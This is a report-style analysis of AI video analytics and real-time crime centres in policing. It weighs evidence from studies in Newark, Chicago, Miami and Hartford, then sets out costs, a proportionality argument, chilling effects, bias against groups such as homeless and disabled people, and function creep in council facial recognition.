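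Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before The Washington Post revealed them. Two council members proposed an ordinance to permit them under new rules, but one of them withdrew it that August. Kirkpatrick would prefer a city-run network. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Louisiana, that plan has stalled because people fear that state or federal agencies would take over the network, especially for immigration enforcement.

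In December 2025 the pause was still in force, but Project NOLA continued to run searches for state and federal agencies. It also kept track of whom the city's police were looking for and sent them "unsolicited" tips when a camera found one of those people. In August 2026, Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* described the network as still operating and adding cameras. It is unclear whether officers have started receiving live alerts again. That same month the council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). The council can regulate the drones fairly easily because they belong to the police.

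Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a public one because anyone who hosts a camera can unplug it, but the hosts are not the people the cameras track. The ACLU objects that a private operator escapes the open-records and privacy laws that apply to government agencies. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worries that police could avoid needing a warrant by letting "the community" do the surveillance. These objections seem stronger than Lagarde's defence. He says he has rules, such as asking police for a case number with every facial recognition request, but he can change them whenever he likes.

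### When watching becomes cheap

Officers who use joined systems mostly praise them for saving time. Benjamin Weir, a police captain in Oklahoma City, told NPR that analysts could work with 40 separate systems, but doing so would slow them down. In Greenville County, South Carolina, deputies combined city video with licence plate data to find a man who had shot an officer and fled.

Officers value seeing a dangerous scene before anyone enters it. This may be the best argument for the centres, because it can protect both the police and the people they meet. Some studies also credit the centres with solving more cases.

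Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, worries about the same savings. A few decades ago, police who wanted to know where someone went had to follow them or sit outside their home. This took so much time and staff that they could track only a few people. She calls this practical limit, which worked alongside the legal ones, "organic friction". As it disappears, police can look into more people for weaker reasons, even if no law has changed.

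The French inspection supports her, although the inspectors favour the software. Some investigators told them that without it they would give up systematic work on video in less serious cases. When watching footage took more effort, police had reason to go through everyone's movements only for more serious crimes, and the software weakens that limit. French police hardly used BriefCam even when they had it, but they had to find out that it existed, teach themselves to use it and deliver the video in person. A centre whose cameras feed directly into a searchable system removes nearly all of those obstacles, so the low French figures are a poor guide to how often its staff will search.

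Michelle Iezzi, a police official in Montgomery County, Maryland, answers critics that "if you're not up to no good, we're not looking at you". That is mostly true of live viewing, since analysts have little time to watch people at random, but less true of searches, which show investigators everyone who fits a description. The claim also depends on the people in charge always agreeing on what "no good" means. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, asks what would happen if a government wanted to silence a group or person. The cameras, the index and what he calls "time machine capabilities" would already be in place.

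Searching footage by hand was slow, which protected people from idle curiosity but also meant seven weeks of watching video when a girl was missing. Ferguson would replace that crude safeguard with rules that lawmakers adopt before police start using a system: limits on how long they store data, regular audits, and restrictions near places such as abortion clinics and immigration courts. A storage limit does the most to curb retracing people's movements, since nobody can search deleted footage. If every search by clothing or vehicle required a case number, entering it would take an analyst a few seconds, and auditors could check whether there was a case.

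## Effects on crime, investigations and emergencies

Precision and recall measure how well software detects events, but not whether it makes anyone safer. An agency might hope that cameras will deter crime, bring officers in time to interrupt an incident, help detectives solve cases, or get help to people in accidents and dangerous crowds.

The evidence for these benefits is very uneven. Dozens of controlled studies indicate that ordinary cameras have a modest deterrent effect, mainly on vehicle and property crime. Several studies link video and real-time crime centres with more solved cases, though most have weak comparison groups. The evidence on interrupting street crime comes from one small randomised trial, which also set patrols aside to respond. The claims about accidents and crowds rest almost entirely on anecdotes. Hardly any of this research tested software that analyses live video.

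### What ordinary cameras deter

Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, reviewed 40 years of evaluations. Overall, crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras relative to comparison areas. Reductions were largest and most consistent in car parks, and were also significant in residential areas. Violent crime and disorder did not fall significantly. They recommend using cameras against vehicle and property crime, alongside other measures.

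Schemes in which staff actively watched the cameras had larger effects than passive ones. A later analysis of 76 studies, summarised by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, found the biggest reductions in crime where security personnel ran the cameras. These findings are the best indirect argument for video analytics, since software lets the same staff watch more cameras. But places that pay people to watch cameras may also do more to prevent crime in other ways. In the car park studies covered by earlier reviews, for example, the cameras came with better lighting, fencing or security guards.

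Cameras deter people only if they expect consequences. In one set of interviews, prisoners were more worried about police responding to what a camera showed than about the camera itself. The effect of cameras also depends on where they are placed. The South Korean study *CCTV 설치로 인한 도시공간 범죄예방효과 분석*, by 김, 허 and 문, found that cameras helped prevent crime but that many stood where crime rarely occurred.

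### Newark: one operator and two patrol cars

By 2011 Newark, New Jersey, had 146 police cameras and two operators on each shift. As the city added cameras, the number of incidents operators detected fell from about 27 a week to about two. Their reports joined the same queue as emergency calls, and operators often did not bother to make them because, as one explained, "by the time the radio car gets there they'll be long gone".

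Piza, Caplan and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol*, sorted 38 camera areas into pairs with similar levels of crime and randomly chose one of each pair for a new approach. An extra operator watched only the chosen areas and radioed incidents directly to two unmarked patrol cars, which had no other calls to answer. The other areas kept the usual system. The trial ran from 8 p.m. to midnight, Wednesday to Saturday, for eleven weeks.

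The extra operator reported 74 incidents, and officers took action in 64 of them (86%), making 39 arrests. In the same weeks of the previous year, the usual system had produced only four detections in these areas. The table compares calls to the police during the trial's hours with those in the same hours in 2010.

| Type of call | Trial areas, 2010 | Trial areas, 2011 | Comparison areas, 2010 | Comparison areas, 2011 |
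|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 40 | 25 | 21 | 34 |
| Disorder | 40 | 45 | 22 | 48 |
| Drugs | 17 | 41 | 21 | 44 |

After adjusting for earlier crime and the size of each area, the researchers estimated that the new approach reduced violence by 48% and disorder by 49%. Disorder rose slightly in the trial areas but more than doubled in the comparison areas. Over the full eleven weeks, including hours when the trial was not running, disorder was 41% lower than expected, but the difference in violence was no longer statistically significant. The approach had no effect on drug calls, although three-quarters of the operator's reports concerned drugs.

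The effects would probably be smaller elsewhere. The trial had only about a 30% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and the researchers used a looser significance threshold than usual. In a trial that small, an estimate usually has to exceed the true effect to count as significant. The trial areas also started with almost twice as many violent calls as the comparison areas, and unusually high counts tend to fall on their own. The researchers adjusted for the earlier counts, but this adjustment is less reliable with only 19 pairs. They found no lasting reduction in violence or disorder in the eleven weeks after the trial.

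The Newark trial is still the strongest evidence that live monitoring can reduce street crime. It tested an extra operator and patrol cars together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Software might do some of the operator's monitoring, but a city would still need to pay for the cars.

There is much less evidence that AI alerts interrupt crimes, consisting of about a dozen useful interventions in France and eleven relevant incidents at Hansaplatz in Hamburg. Security companies report better results. In Moon (2025), *Theft declining at CCTV-covered businesses, but petty crimes persist*, the South Korean company S-1 reports that more than 38% of attempted thefts at businesses ended when the suspect noticed the cameras or set off a security response. S-1 produced these counts itself and had no comparison group of businesses without its system.

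### Solved cases in Chicago and Miami

Studies of real-time crime centres mostly measure clearance. Police clear a case by arresting and charging someone, or "by exception" when they have enough evidence for an arrest but cannot make one, for instance because the suspect has died.

Chicago opened real-time crime centres in 20 of its 23 police districts between 2017 and 2019. *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?* (Arietti, 2023) uses the different opening dates to compare changes in clearance rates in districts that had a centre with changes in districts that did not yet have one. If the rate rose by three percentage points in the first group and by one point in the second, the estimated effect of the centres would be two points.

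The centres were associated with relative increases of 5% in the clearance rate for violent crime and 12% in the rate for property crime. Chicago police cleared about 40% of violent crimes and 16.5% of property crimes over the study period, so increases of this size would raise the rates to roughly 42% and 18.5%.

Arietti also repeated the analysis without cases cleared by exception, which made up almost half of cleared violent cases other than homicides and a quarter of cleared property cases. Without them, the increases for violent and property crime were not statistically significant, although the increase for all crime was much the same. It is therefore uncertain whether the centres led to more arrests for violence or theft. However, a centre may help to solve crimes in neighbouring districts, in which case this method would underestimate its effect.

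In an earlier evaluation described by Arietti, Hollywood and colleagues used the same approach to study crime itself and estimated that the Chicago centres reduced it by 3% to 17%.

In Miami, researchers compared 648 violent crimes that received help from the city's real-time crime centre with a random sample of other violent crimes. The odds of clearance were 66% higher for cases with help, after adjusting for other case features. If police would have cleared 40% of those cases without help, they would have cleared about 53% with it. Cases with help did not take less time to clear.

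A weakness of the Miami study is that the centre assisted with only 3% of violent crimes, and analysts may have chosen cases that already looked solvable, such as a robbery in front of a working camera. The researchers adjusted for many features of each case and checked how sensitive the results were, but they could not adjust for a detective's hunch that a case was worth sending to the centre. The Chicago study largely avoids this problem because it counts every crime in a district, which may be one reason it found much smaller effects.

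### Where Hartford's 442% comes from

Milestone Systems supplies video software to the city of Hartford, Connecticut. Its case study, *Data-driven policing transforms the City of Hartford's fight against crime*, advertises "a 442% increase in the solvability of shooting cases" with video. Security Journal Americas' *City of Hartford improves public safety and case solvability* credits the increase to Milestone's software combined with gunshot detection, number-plate recognition and video analytics.

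The number comes from Barao and Mastroianni (2024), in *Creating Solvability With Real-Time Crime Centers (RTCCs)*, who studied all 243 criminal shootings that injured or killed someone in Hartford in 2022 and 2023. Their tables imply these counts:

```
                 solved   unsolved   share solved   odds
with video         73        52          58%        73 / 52 = 1.40
without video      32        86          27%        32 / 86 = 0.37

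odds ratio = 1.40 / 0.37 = 3.8
```

Police solved 58% of cases with video and 27% of those without, so cases with video were slightly more than twice as likely to be solved. After adjusting for 17 other features of the cases and investigations, the odds of solving a case were 5.4 times as high with video (442% higher). Odds are solved cases divided by unsolved cases, so they rise faster than the chance of solving a case. The estimate is also imprecise, as the published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 2.3 to 13.

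The researchers compared cases with and without video. This does not isolate the effect of having a crime centre, because detectives without one could still collect recordings from a shop. The researchers also counted video only if it showed the shooting, a suspect, a vehicle or something else helpful to the case. That makes the result partly circular, because footage that leads to a suspect is more likely to count as helpful.

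Hartford's analysts assisted with 209 of the 243 cases, and police solved 46% of those, compared with 24% of the other 34. But analysts assisted with every killing, and killings also received more forensic work, so this difference does not isolate the centre's effect either. The co-author, Chris Mastroianni, supervises the centre, so he knows its work but also has an interest in the result.

The study supports the more modest claim that useful video helps to solve shootings, but it does not support the trade report's list of technologies. It found no significant association between solving a case and either gunshot alerts or number-plate searches, and it did not test video analytics.

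In one case, gunshot sensors detected 19 shots that nobody had reported by phone and located the shooting. Staff at the centre recognised what was happening on camera, watched the suspect run behind a building and sent his picture to officers, who found him there with the gun.

### When better detection looks like more crime

Baltimore copied Chicago's model in 2018. In *The relationship between crime information centers and crime*, Lawrence, Peterson and March (2025) used ten years of crime data to compare places covered by four of the city's district centres with a weighted mix of other places that had similar crime before the centres opened. Results varied by district, but recorded crime generally increased, especially crimes against people and crimes outdoors. The researchers think police were probably detecting and recording crimes that would otherwise have gone unreported.

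That explanation is plausible. Suppose a district has 100 assaults a year and police record 40 of them. A new centre deters ten assaults, and police now record half of the remaining 90. The official figure rises 12.5%, from 40 to 45, although actual assaults have fallen by 10%. But the same explanation could be used to excuse a centre that did nothing to reduce crime. Hospital admissions for assault or surveys of victims would help distinguish the two cases, because they depend less on what police detect.

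Stults, Brancale and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Violence and Gun Crime in Tallahassee and Leon County, Florida*, saw a similar pattern with new number-plate readers. Recorded incidents seem to have increased briefly after installation, probably because of better detection, and vehicle theft improved only gradually. After the area's crime centre became a joint operation between agencies, vehicle theft, which had been rising, began to fall. Trends in recovered vehicles and arrests on warrants also improved, while several broader measures of crime hardly changed. A centre would plausibly help most with cases that depend on finding a known car or person. But a change in trend is weaker evidence than a comparison with similar places, because other causes may have changed at the same time.

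Police departments often publish simpler before-and-after comparisons. In Irvine, California, property crime fell by 11% and violent crime by about 10% in the year after a centre opened, according to Police1 (2025). Without a comparison city, nobody can tell how much of the fall the centre caused.

Seattle Police Department's *New Analysis* (2026) reports that the department's centre triples the odds of an arrest, based on 220,000 emergency responses over nine months. It does not explain how the department matched responses with analysts' help to similar responses without it. Analysts may be more likely to join a call when a suspect is still nearby or on camera, which would make an arrest more likely even without their help. The city's inspector general has commissioned an independent evaluation from the University of Pennsylvania, which should provide a better test.

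### Accidents and crowds

Emergencies are probably the least controversial use of video analytics. Gangdong, a district of Seoul, uses software that alerts operators to smoke and to people collapsing or wandering, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Gangdong-gu Builds a Smart and Safe City with AI CCTV*. Such alerts could save lives, particularly at night when nobody is around to call for help. To measure the benefit, a city would need to compare how quickly ambulances arrived and what happened to patients with and without alerts. No such comparison seems to be available for Gangdong or for the European systems described earlier.

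Accounts of emergency responses can also focus on a different outcome, such as an arrest. In one example from Seattle police, staff used the centre's cameras to check on a person who had reportedly overdosed. An analyst noticed a man nearby whose clothes matched those of a suspect in an assault two weeks earlier, and officers arrested him within an hour. The department presents this as a success for the assault victim but does not say what happened to the person they were checking on.

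It is hard to measure whether video analytics prevents crowd crushes, because there is no record of a crush that didn't happen. Density alerts in the French trial were mostly correct, but this shows only that software can measure crowd density.

The crush in Seoul's Itaewon district on 29 October 2022, which killed 159 people, shows why measuring crowd density may not be enough. Police received 11 emergency calls about dangerous crowding in the hours before it, according to transcripts released by South Korean police. The first caller warned almost four hours ahead that people could be crushed to death. An automatic count might have been harder to dismiss than a phone call, and it could have shown the danger growing minute by minute. But the police already had warnings and did not act on them in time. A density alert would have needed a response plan, with someone authorised to close the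 alley and enough officers to do it.

Evaluators could test crowd software without waiting for another disaster by comparing days with and without alerts. They could measure how long a station or street stays above a safe density, and how quickly staff close an entrance or redirect people.

### Isolating what the software adds

Evaluations that isolate the effect of AI are hard to find, even in South Korea, where cities use it widely. In its summary of the 40-year review, the Victorian Government in Australia notes that nobody had yet tested whether newer monitoring technology is effective. Barao and Mastroianni also warn that earlier research does not cover recent tools such as video analytics and facial recognition.

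Agencies rarely change only the software. A new system often comes with better cameras, more staff, training and a patrol that can respond, as well as publicity that might deter people. If crime then falls, any of these could be the cause.

The effect of cameras is hard to measure partly because agencies sensibly put them where crime is worst. Seoul planned to install 1,796 new intelligent cameras in 449 high-risk areas, chosen using nine indicators including crime rates, according to The Korea Times (2025). Some of those areas will have had an unusually bad year and would improve without cameras. Others may have deeper problems that keep crime high, making the cameras look useless. A fair comparison needs areas that had just as much crime but did not get the cameras, or got them later.

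The software is easier to test than a whole system because an agency can switch off its alerts while leaving everything else in place. Operators would receive alerts on randomly chosen shifts, while on the rest the software would record its alerts without showing them. Reviewers who did not know whether alerts had been shown would count the real incidents in the footage and compare how many the operators noticed and how quickly help arrived. The review would also identify incidents that the software missed.

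Such a trial need not be very long. Suppose operators notice 20% of incidents without alerts and 40% with them. About 80 incidents under each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 500-camera city described earlier, with two incidents a day, would need 80 days to reach the total of 160. Reviewing the footage would be the expensive part, though the city could review only busy cameras and add staged incidents.

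The trial would not measure deterrence, because people in the street would not know whether the alerts were on. A city would have to randomise whole areas to test deterrence. Newark's experience suggests it would need many more than 38 areas or a much longer trial.

### Costs beside benefits

Published costs usually cover equipment but not the people who use it. Arietti reports that American centres cost between several hundred thousand dollars and $11 million to set up. The table lists some known costs alongside the measured results.

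| System | Known cost | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago's district centres | $10.6 million, plus $600,000 a year | Crime down 3–17%, with clearance up 5% for violent crime and 12% for property crime |
| Tallahassee's joint centre | $317,427 in recurring costs in 2023, and an estimated $72,000 in 2024, without analysts' pay | Better trends in vehicle theft, vehicle recovery and warrant arrests |
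| Seoul's digital safe city project | 51.3 billion won ($37 million) in 2025 | No outcome figures published with the budget |
| French trial | About €886,000 in contracts | About a dozen incidents that staff would otherwise have missed |

A rough calculation for Chicago shows how much the missing staff costs matter. At the average number of cases per district, the estimated increases in clearance would mean about 15 more cleared cases per district each month, or some 3,500 a year across 20 centres. Spread over five years, the equipment costs $2.7 million a year, or about $770 per additional cleared case, excluding staff.

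Each centre also has two officers, a supervisor and an analyst. If those 80 posts cost $100,000 each, the total rises to about $3,000 per case, and more if several shifts share the work. That could be good value for a robbery but not for minor shoplifting. If the increase is mostly cases cleared without an arrest, it would be poor value for either.

The French contracts cost roughly €74,000 for each incident that staff would otherwise have missed, excluding operators' time. A permanent system in a quieter place might cost much less per incident.

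Financial News' *Korean-style surveillance society?* (2025) puts South Korea's spending at 3.5 trillion won for 380,000 public cameras, or about 9.2 million won ($6,600) each. Only a city that already owns cameras can reasonably leave out their cost when deciding whether to add software. The Victorian Government advises its councils that other ways to make crime harder to commit in a place may be cheaper and more effective than CCTV.

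## Is the monitoring proportionate? The argument step by step

Software can detect the right events and still do more harm than good. Lawyers test for this by asking whether a measure is proportionate, usually in four steps. The measure must serve a legitimate aim. It must help to achieve that aim (suitability), and there must be no less intrusive measure that would work about as well (necessity). Its benefit must also outweigh the harm to the people affected (balance). A measure that fails any of these steps is disproportionate.

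Philosophers have raised much the same questions. In *Just surveillance?*, Macnish (2013) draws on just war theory to ask who is conducting the surveillance, why, and whether it is necessary and proportionate.

Nobody can sensibly answer these questions for video analytics as a whole. CNCDH's *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), the French human rights commission's opinion on the Olympic trial, adopts the CNIL's view that the risks depend on what the software looks for. Hardly anyone minds a fire alert, but an alert for walking the wrong way implies that there is a right way to walk, which the commission found too rigid an idea of public order. Each combination of place, event and hours therefore needs its own argument. This takes work, but it stops a city from using a rescue on a railway line to justify cameras in a square.

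### A legitimate aim

An agency has to name a lawful purpose and show that the danger exists at the place it wants to monitor. This is the easiest step, because nobody disputes that police may try to stop assaults, and the CNCDH itself accepts that cameras in some places can contribute to public safety. But it wants every application for cameras to set out the risks that justify them.

Agencies have little reason to be precise about their aims, and a vague aim makes the later steps impossible to judge. An agency can test a specific aim, such as "getting help within three minutes to anyone attacked on this square between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m." North Tyneside council in the north of England uses its AI cameras, among other things, to "track suspicious persons and activity", according to a document obtained by Liberty Investigates. That aim is so vague that it is hard to imagine a result that would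 show the cameras had failed.

The aim of monitoring can also shift. At a June 2026 hearing, the Green member Vasili Franco worried that the real purpose in Berlin had changed from reducing crime to directing patrols better (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll*, 2026). That aim has no natural limit, because police can direct patrols best if the whole city is on camera.

La Quadrature du Net's *Algorithmic Video Surveillance* makes the more fundamental objection that "public disorder" is a political idea, which draws attention to the street and away from other harms. Supporters of cameras often promise to protect women, for example, but the association cites a figure that 91% of attacks on women come from someone the victim knows, mostly at home, at work or in other private places. This is a good argument against overselling cameras, and perhaps for spending the money elsewhere, but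 it does not make the aim illegitimate, because a woman attacked by a stranger at a tram stop still needs help.

### Suitability

The agency must next show that the software contributes to its stated aim. Macnish (2012), in *Unblinking Eyes*, argues that this requirement is moral as well as practical. Just as it is unjust to start a war with no chance of success, he argues, surveillance that cannot achieve its purpose is gratuitous, and he calls it pernicious if it also invades people's privacy.

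To meet this requirement, the software only has to help. Intrusion alerts meet it fairly easily, because most of them were correct in the French trial and several led to an intervention. Newark's experiment also supports the general idea that a watcher with a patrol car on call can reduce street violence. The case for software that looks for fights is much weaker. About 1% of the alerts at Hansaplatz in Hamburg were relevant to the police, and nobody knows how many fights the software missed.

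Berlin's police president, Barbara Slowik Meisel, told the hearing that crime had fallen wherever police had introduced video monitoring, including at Hamburg's main station, on Cologne's cathedral square and in a Munich park. She added that cameras were never the only measure in such places. Some of these systems rely on officers watching ordinary live video, so their results are poor evidence for behaviour analysis even if the cameras caused the fall.

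Supporters can reply that the software will improve. Burkard Dregger, a Christian Democrat, asked Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club whether he also expected technical progress. Marx answered that neither of them could predict the future, and that a pilot project on hundreds of thousands of people should meet higher standards than laboratory research.

Both have a point. Developers need real footage, so a trial of imperfect software can be justified. But the aim of a trial is knowledge, and it has to be designed to produce it. A trial fails by this standard if nobody counts the fights the software missed, even when the software turns out to be good.

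Macnish imagines a station that installs software to find terrorists, but the software only ever reunites lost children with their parents. He asks whether this would justify the installation and leaves the question open. Under a strict test it would not, because the original aim justified a particular number of cameras and degree of intrusion. The station could make a new case for a system that finds lost children, but that system would probably need fewer cameras and no monitoring for abandoned luggage.

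### Necessity and the alternatives

At this step the agency must show that nothing less intrusive would work about as well. According to the CNCDH, France's Constitutional Council set a strict version of this rule for police drones. The prefect must check either that police have no means that intrude less on privacy, or that using those means would seriously endanger officers.

Most of the difficulty lies in the words "about as well", because opponents can nearly always name a less intrusive measure and supporters can nearly always reply that it costs more or works slightly less well.

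| Measure | What it does to people nearby | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Better lighting | Collects no data | Call for help |
| Fences or platform doors | Collect no data but restrict movement | Protect an open square |
| Patrols or station staff | Officers see people and may stop them, but do not film everyone | Be everywhere at once |
| Ordinary CCTV | Records everyone, while operators watch a few | Alert anyone to a scene that nobody is watching |
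| Software limited to one zone and certain hours | Analyses the people who are there at those times | Detect anything outside them |
| Software on every camera at all hours | Analyses everyone | Respond without staff |

Lighting deserves more attention in these debates. In a randomised trial at public housing developments in New York, temporary lighting towers reduced serious outdoor crime at night by roughly a third. There seems to be no evidence of that quality for software that analyses behaviour. A city that has not tried to light a dark square properly can hardly claim that it needs to score the movements of everyone who crosses it. Kottbusser Tor and similar junctions may already be well lit, in which case the alternative to consider is patrols.

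Patrols can do things that software cannot, such as calming an argument before anyone throws a punch, but they are expensive. Keeping two officers on a square around the clock takes about ten posts, once nights, holidays and sickness are included. It is also not obvious that patrols intrude less than video monitoring. Macnish points to police stop-and-search, which in practice shows a high degree of prejudice against some age and ethnic groups. An operator at a safe distance has more time to think and less reason to feel threatened. However, an officer who knows the square would recognise the man who sleeps by the station entrance every afternoon, and a remote operator may not.

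Saving money does not by itself make a measure necessary; otherwise any saving would justify any amount of surveillance. But cost does matter when the alternative is unaffordable, and Berlin's best argument on this point concerns guarding buildings. Slowik Meisel explained that when someone shoots at a business with several branches, police may have to guard six to eight more sites overnight. Insisting on officers at each door would be unreasonable if a camera and a nearby patrol could protect the sites equally well.

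Necessity also limits how much an agency may use a measure. The CNCDH holds that, as a matter of principle, a camera should not be active 24 hours a day, all year. If most assaults on a square happen on weekend nights, that may justify analysis at those times, but it does little to justify analysis on a Tuesday morning, when the software would be scoring people on their way to the doctor.

### Balance: does a machine's gaze intrude?

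The last step is to weigh the remaining benefit against the harm to everyone in view. The two sides disagree about whether it harms someone when a computer analyses their movements and no person ever looks. According to a 2012 ACLU post on government eavesdropping, commentators including James Jay Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, assumed that monitoring by a machine alone does not truly invade privacy.

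Macnish gives a good example in support of this view. Jessica walks into a shop that sells lingerie and sex toys, and the camera operator is her ex-boyfriend, John. If he were standing in the street, she could see him and come back another day, but she has no idea that he is watching through the camera. Jessica's identity would not lead automated software to follow her, and probably nobody would ever see the recording unless something happened. As a different remedy, the criminologist Clive Norris suggested to Macnish putting up photographs of the camera operators in the streets they watch.

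In a 2019 report for the American Civil Liberties Union, Jay Stanley rejects the distinction between human and machine watchers. He argues that people fear the bad consequences of being watched rather than human attention itself. They speak freely among strangers in a city, or to a priest who must keep their secrets, because they are confident that what they say will not hurt them later. A computer that can send a security guard or put someone on a watch list can hurt them, so they will learn to fear it as much as a human watcher. He compares the feeling to driving with a police car right behind.

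Stanley's account explains why few people mind a camera that only detects smoke. It explains less well why Jessica would object to John watching her even if he never told anyone and nothing came of it. Being seen and being judged are better understood as two separate harms. Software can reduce the first because it has no curiosity, but it increases the second because it judges everyone instead of the few people an operator has time for.

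Whether software reduces human prying depends on what the operator can still see. Macnish distinguishes a "blinkered" operator, who sees only the scenes the software flags, from an "unblinkered" one, who receives alerts but can still look at any camera. Only the blinkered version offers much privacy, but the gain could be large. The four cameras at Hansaplatz film 96 hours of video a day, and officers checking 19 one-minute alerts would see about 0.3% of it.

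But restricting police to the footage the software flags is safe only if the software misses very little. In 2012, Macnish thought it missed too much and recommended leaving the operators' view unrestricted for most purposes until it improved. That recommendation still seems right for detecting fights, because nobody has measured how many the software misses. Police therefore keep watching, and the public doesn't get the promised privacy.

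In Hamburg, by contrast, human watching has so far increased alongside the AI, though the software may yet reduce it. The sociologist Philipp Knopp told the Berlin hearing that officers used to watch the Hansaplatz video alongside their paperwork. As the police expanded video monitoring along with the AI, they set up a control room solely for watching video. An agency that makes the privacy argument could easily support it by publishing how many hours of video its staff watched before and after adopting the software.

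### What people stop doing

People who expect a camera to judge them may avoid lawful behaviour that might look wrong, which researchers call a chilling effect. Stanley thinks anomaly detection would be especially bad, writing that "a more conformity-inducing system is hard to imagine". He argues that people would learn that unusual movements attract attention and would start to monitor themselves.

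The fear has some basis. ICNL, an organisation that works on civil society law, describes how police in Phoenix, Arizona, used cameras, plate readers and drones to follow the leaders of a peaceful protest for hours, waiting for any pretext to arrest them, such as stepping off the pavement. Anyone who knows this has a reason to stay at home or behave very carefully.

The chilling effect is hard to measure, and most of the research concerns the internet rather than cameras. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney describes a natural experiment created by Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American mass surveillance. He compared visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the leaks, and found a fall of between 20% and 30%. The comparison measures what people did rather than what they said, and reading those articles is legal.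 But the readers were worried about an intelligence agency that could link their reading to their names, and someone crossing a square has less to fear from software that does not identify people.

The evidence most relevant to street cameras comes from China, where researchers used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and matched them with 136,330 protests. Cities with more capacity for facial recognition had fewer protests, and the link was strongest where cameras were densest. Even these findings do not isolate a chilling effect, because police may have detained organisers before a protest could grow, and governments that suppress protest in other ways may also buy more technology.

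Other studies rely on what people report. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) describes a survey experiment in Kazakhstan, a method that gives randomly chosen groups different information or questions and compares their answers. Interviews with 44 people in Uganda and Zimbabwe documented how fear of surveillance affects political participation. Such work can reveal motives that visitor counts cannot. The results may not carry over to a democracy, where the police are less likely to punish people for their opinions, although the Phoenix case is a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

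Self-reports are direct evidence that people feel uneasy, and unease is itself a harm. They are weaker evidence of changed behaviour, because people may exaggerate their reaction to a system they oppose, or adapt without noticing. Interviews held in the square also miss anyone who has stopped going there. Markus Müller of Fraunhofer says 84% to 85% of people surveyed in Mannheim like the system there, but a majority can approve of something that harms a minority. At Hansaplatz, social workers told Knopp's team that people were avoiding the square. Knopp added that the police had taken many measures there and that video surveillance alone did not explain the avoidance.

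A city could learn more about the chill by switching the analysis on and off in randomly chosen weeks, putting up a clear sign each time, and comparing how many people sat down for more than ten minutes. The cameras could count them. The signs would matter because people react to what they believe the software does rather than to what it does. In France, the CNCDH found that camera signs were rare, small and easy to miss, and feared that people who had heard about facial recognition in the news would assume the worst. A sign listing the events the software looks for might therefore reduce the chill as well as inform people.

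The chilling effect of event detection has not been measured, but for now it is reasonable to assume it exists. It is probably small on an ordinary shopping street and larger outside a political party's office or a clinic, or at a planned demonstration.

### Who carries the cost

Human operators do not spread their attention fairly, so software should be compared with them and not with an ideal observer. Macnish summarises a study from 1995 and 1996 in which Norris and Gary Armstrong spent 592 hours with 25 British operators. Teenagers made up less than 15% of the population, but 39% of the people operators chose to follow and 65% of those they followed for no obvious reason. The operators' 888 targeted observations led to 12 arrests. Macnish warns that the study was already old and covered only three sites, but he knew of nothing more thorough.

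Software could improve on this, since it has no personal dislike of teenagers. But it can be unfair in a different way, depending on which events trigger alerts. La Quadrature du Net points to alerts for "loitering", for people lying on the ground and for groups outside building entrances. These rules apply to everyone, but they mostly catch homeless people, sex workers and young people from poorer districts, who have fewer private places to sit, work or meet.

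Exposure matters even when the software treats everyone identically. Suppose it raises one false alert for every 100,000 minutes that a person spends in view:

| Person | Minutes in view a year | False alerts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Commuter who crosses for two minutes, twice a day, on 250 days | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Homeless person who spends ten hours a day there | 219,000 | 2.2 |
| The same person, if lying down makes a false alert five times as likely | 219,000 | 11 |

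The commuter would trigger a false alert about once a century, while the homeless person might trigger one a month. A survey of people crossing the square would mostly reach commuters.

Agencies also choose where the cameras go, and people with influence can object. Berlin's police planned to include the state parliament building in their first tests. Members protested that people who came to speak to their representatives might feel watched, and Senator Iris Spranger withdrew the plan. Martin Matz of the governing Social Democrats called the idea outright stupidity. Niklas Schrader of the Left party pointed out that clients of the doctors' surgeries, law firms and drug counselling services at Kottbusser Tor also need confidentiality, but Kottbusser Tor stayed on the list of sites.

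Errors may also affect some groups more than others. The CNCDH notes that facial recognition has made more mistakes with people of African descent, especially women. Those findings cannot simply be applied to event detection, which does not match faces, and tests of the pedestrian detectors in cars have given mixed results on skin colour. The consequences of errors also differ. A detector that misses someone will not report them for loitering, but it will also not raise an alert if they fall on the tracks, and it may report their suitcase as abandoned.

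Macnish found a subtler example in SUBITO, a European research project on unattended luggage. To identify whether two people were together, its developers used a model of how pedestrians keep their distance from each other. People from different cultures walk differently in company, so if a non-Western traveller left a bag with a non-Western friend, a system using a model that fits Westerners might not identify them as companions. Programmers must first discover such a fault, but Macnish adds that they can then correct it everywhere at once, which is harder to do with the prejudices of hundreds of operators.

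The biggest gap in the evidence concerns disabled people. Wheelchairs count as abnormal in some test footage. Tech Policy Press' *Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects for Disabled Protestors* argues that tools for identifying people in masks make protests riskier for disabled people, some of whom wear masks as a precaution.

The CNCDH considers such biases almost impossible to find by inspecting a trained model, but thinks agencies can detect discrimination in how the software is used. They could compare false alerts per hour of presence for different groups, and ask wheelchair users and people with an unusual gait to move through the scene during testing. Without such figures, an agency has no basis for saying its software treats everyone alike.

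### Council cameras that recognise faces

Monitoring that is proportionate when approved may not stay so, because a system can spread to purposes other than the one it was approved for. This is called function creep, and cameras with several built-in functions make it easy. In August 2026, Liberty Investigates and The Times reported that at least two English councils were scanning faces in real time with AI cameras. Preston had enabled facial recognition on 130 cameras and North Tyneside on 193, and neither had consulted the public. Buyers of this kind of camera can also choose to switch on functions that look for weapons, trespass or "aggressive behaviour".

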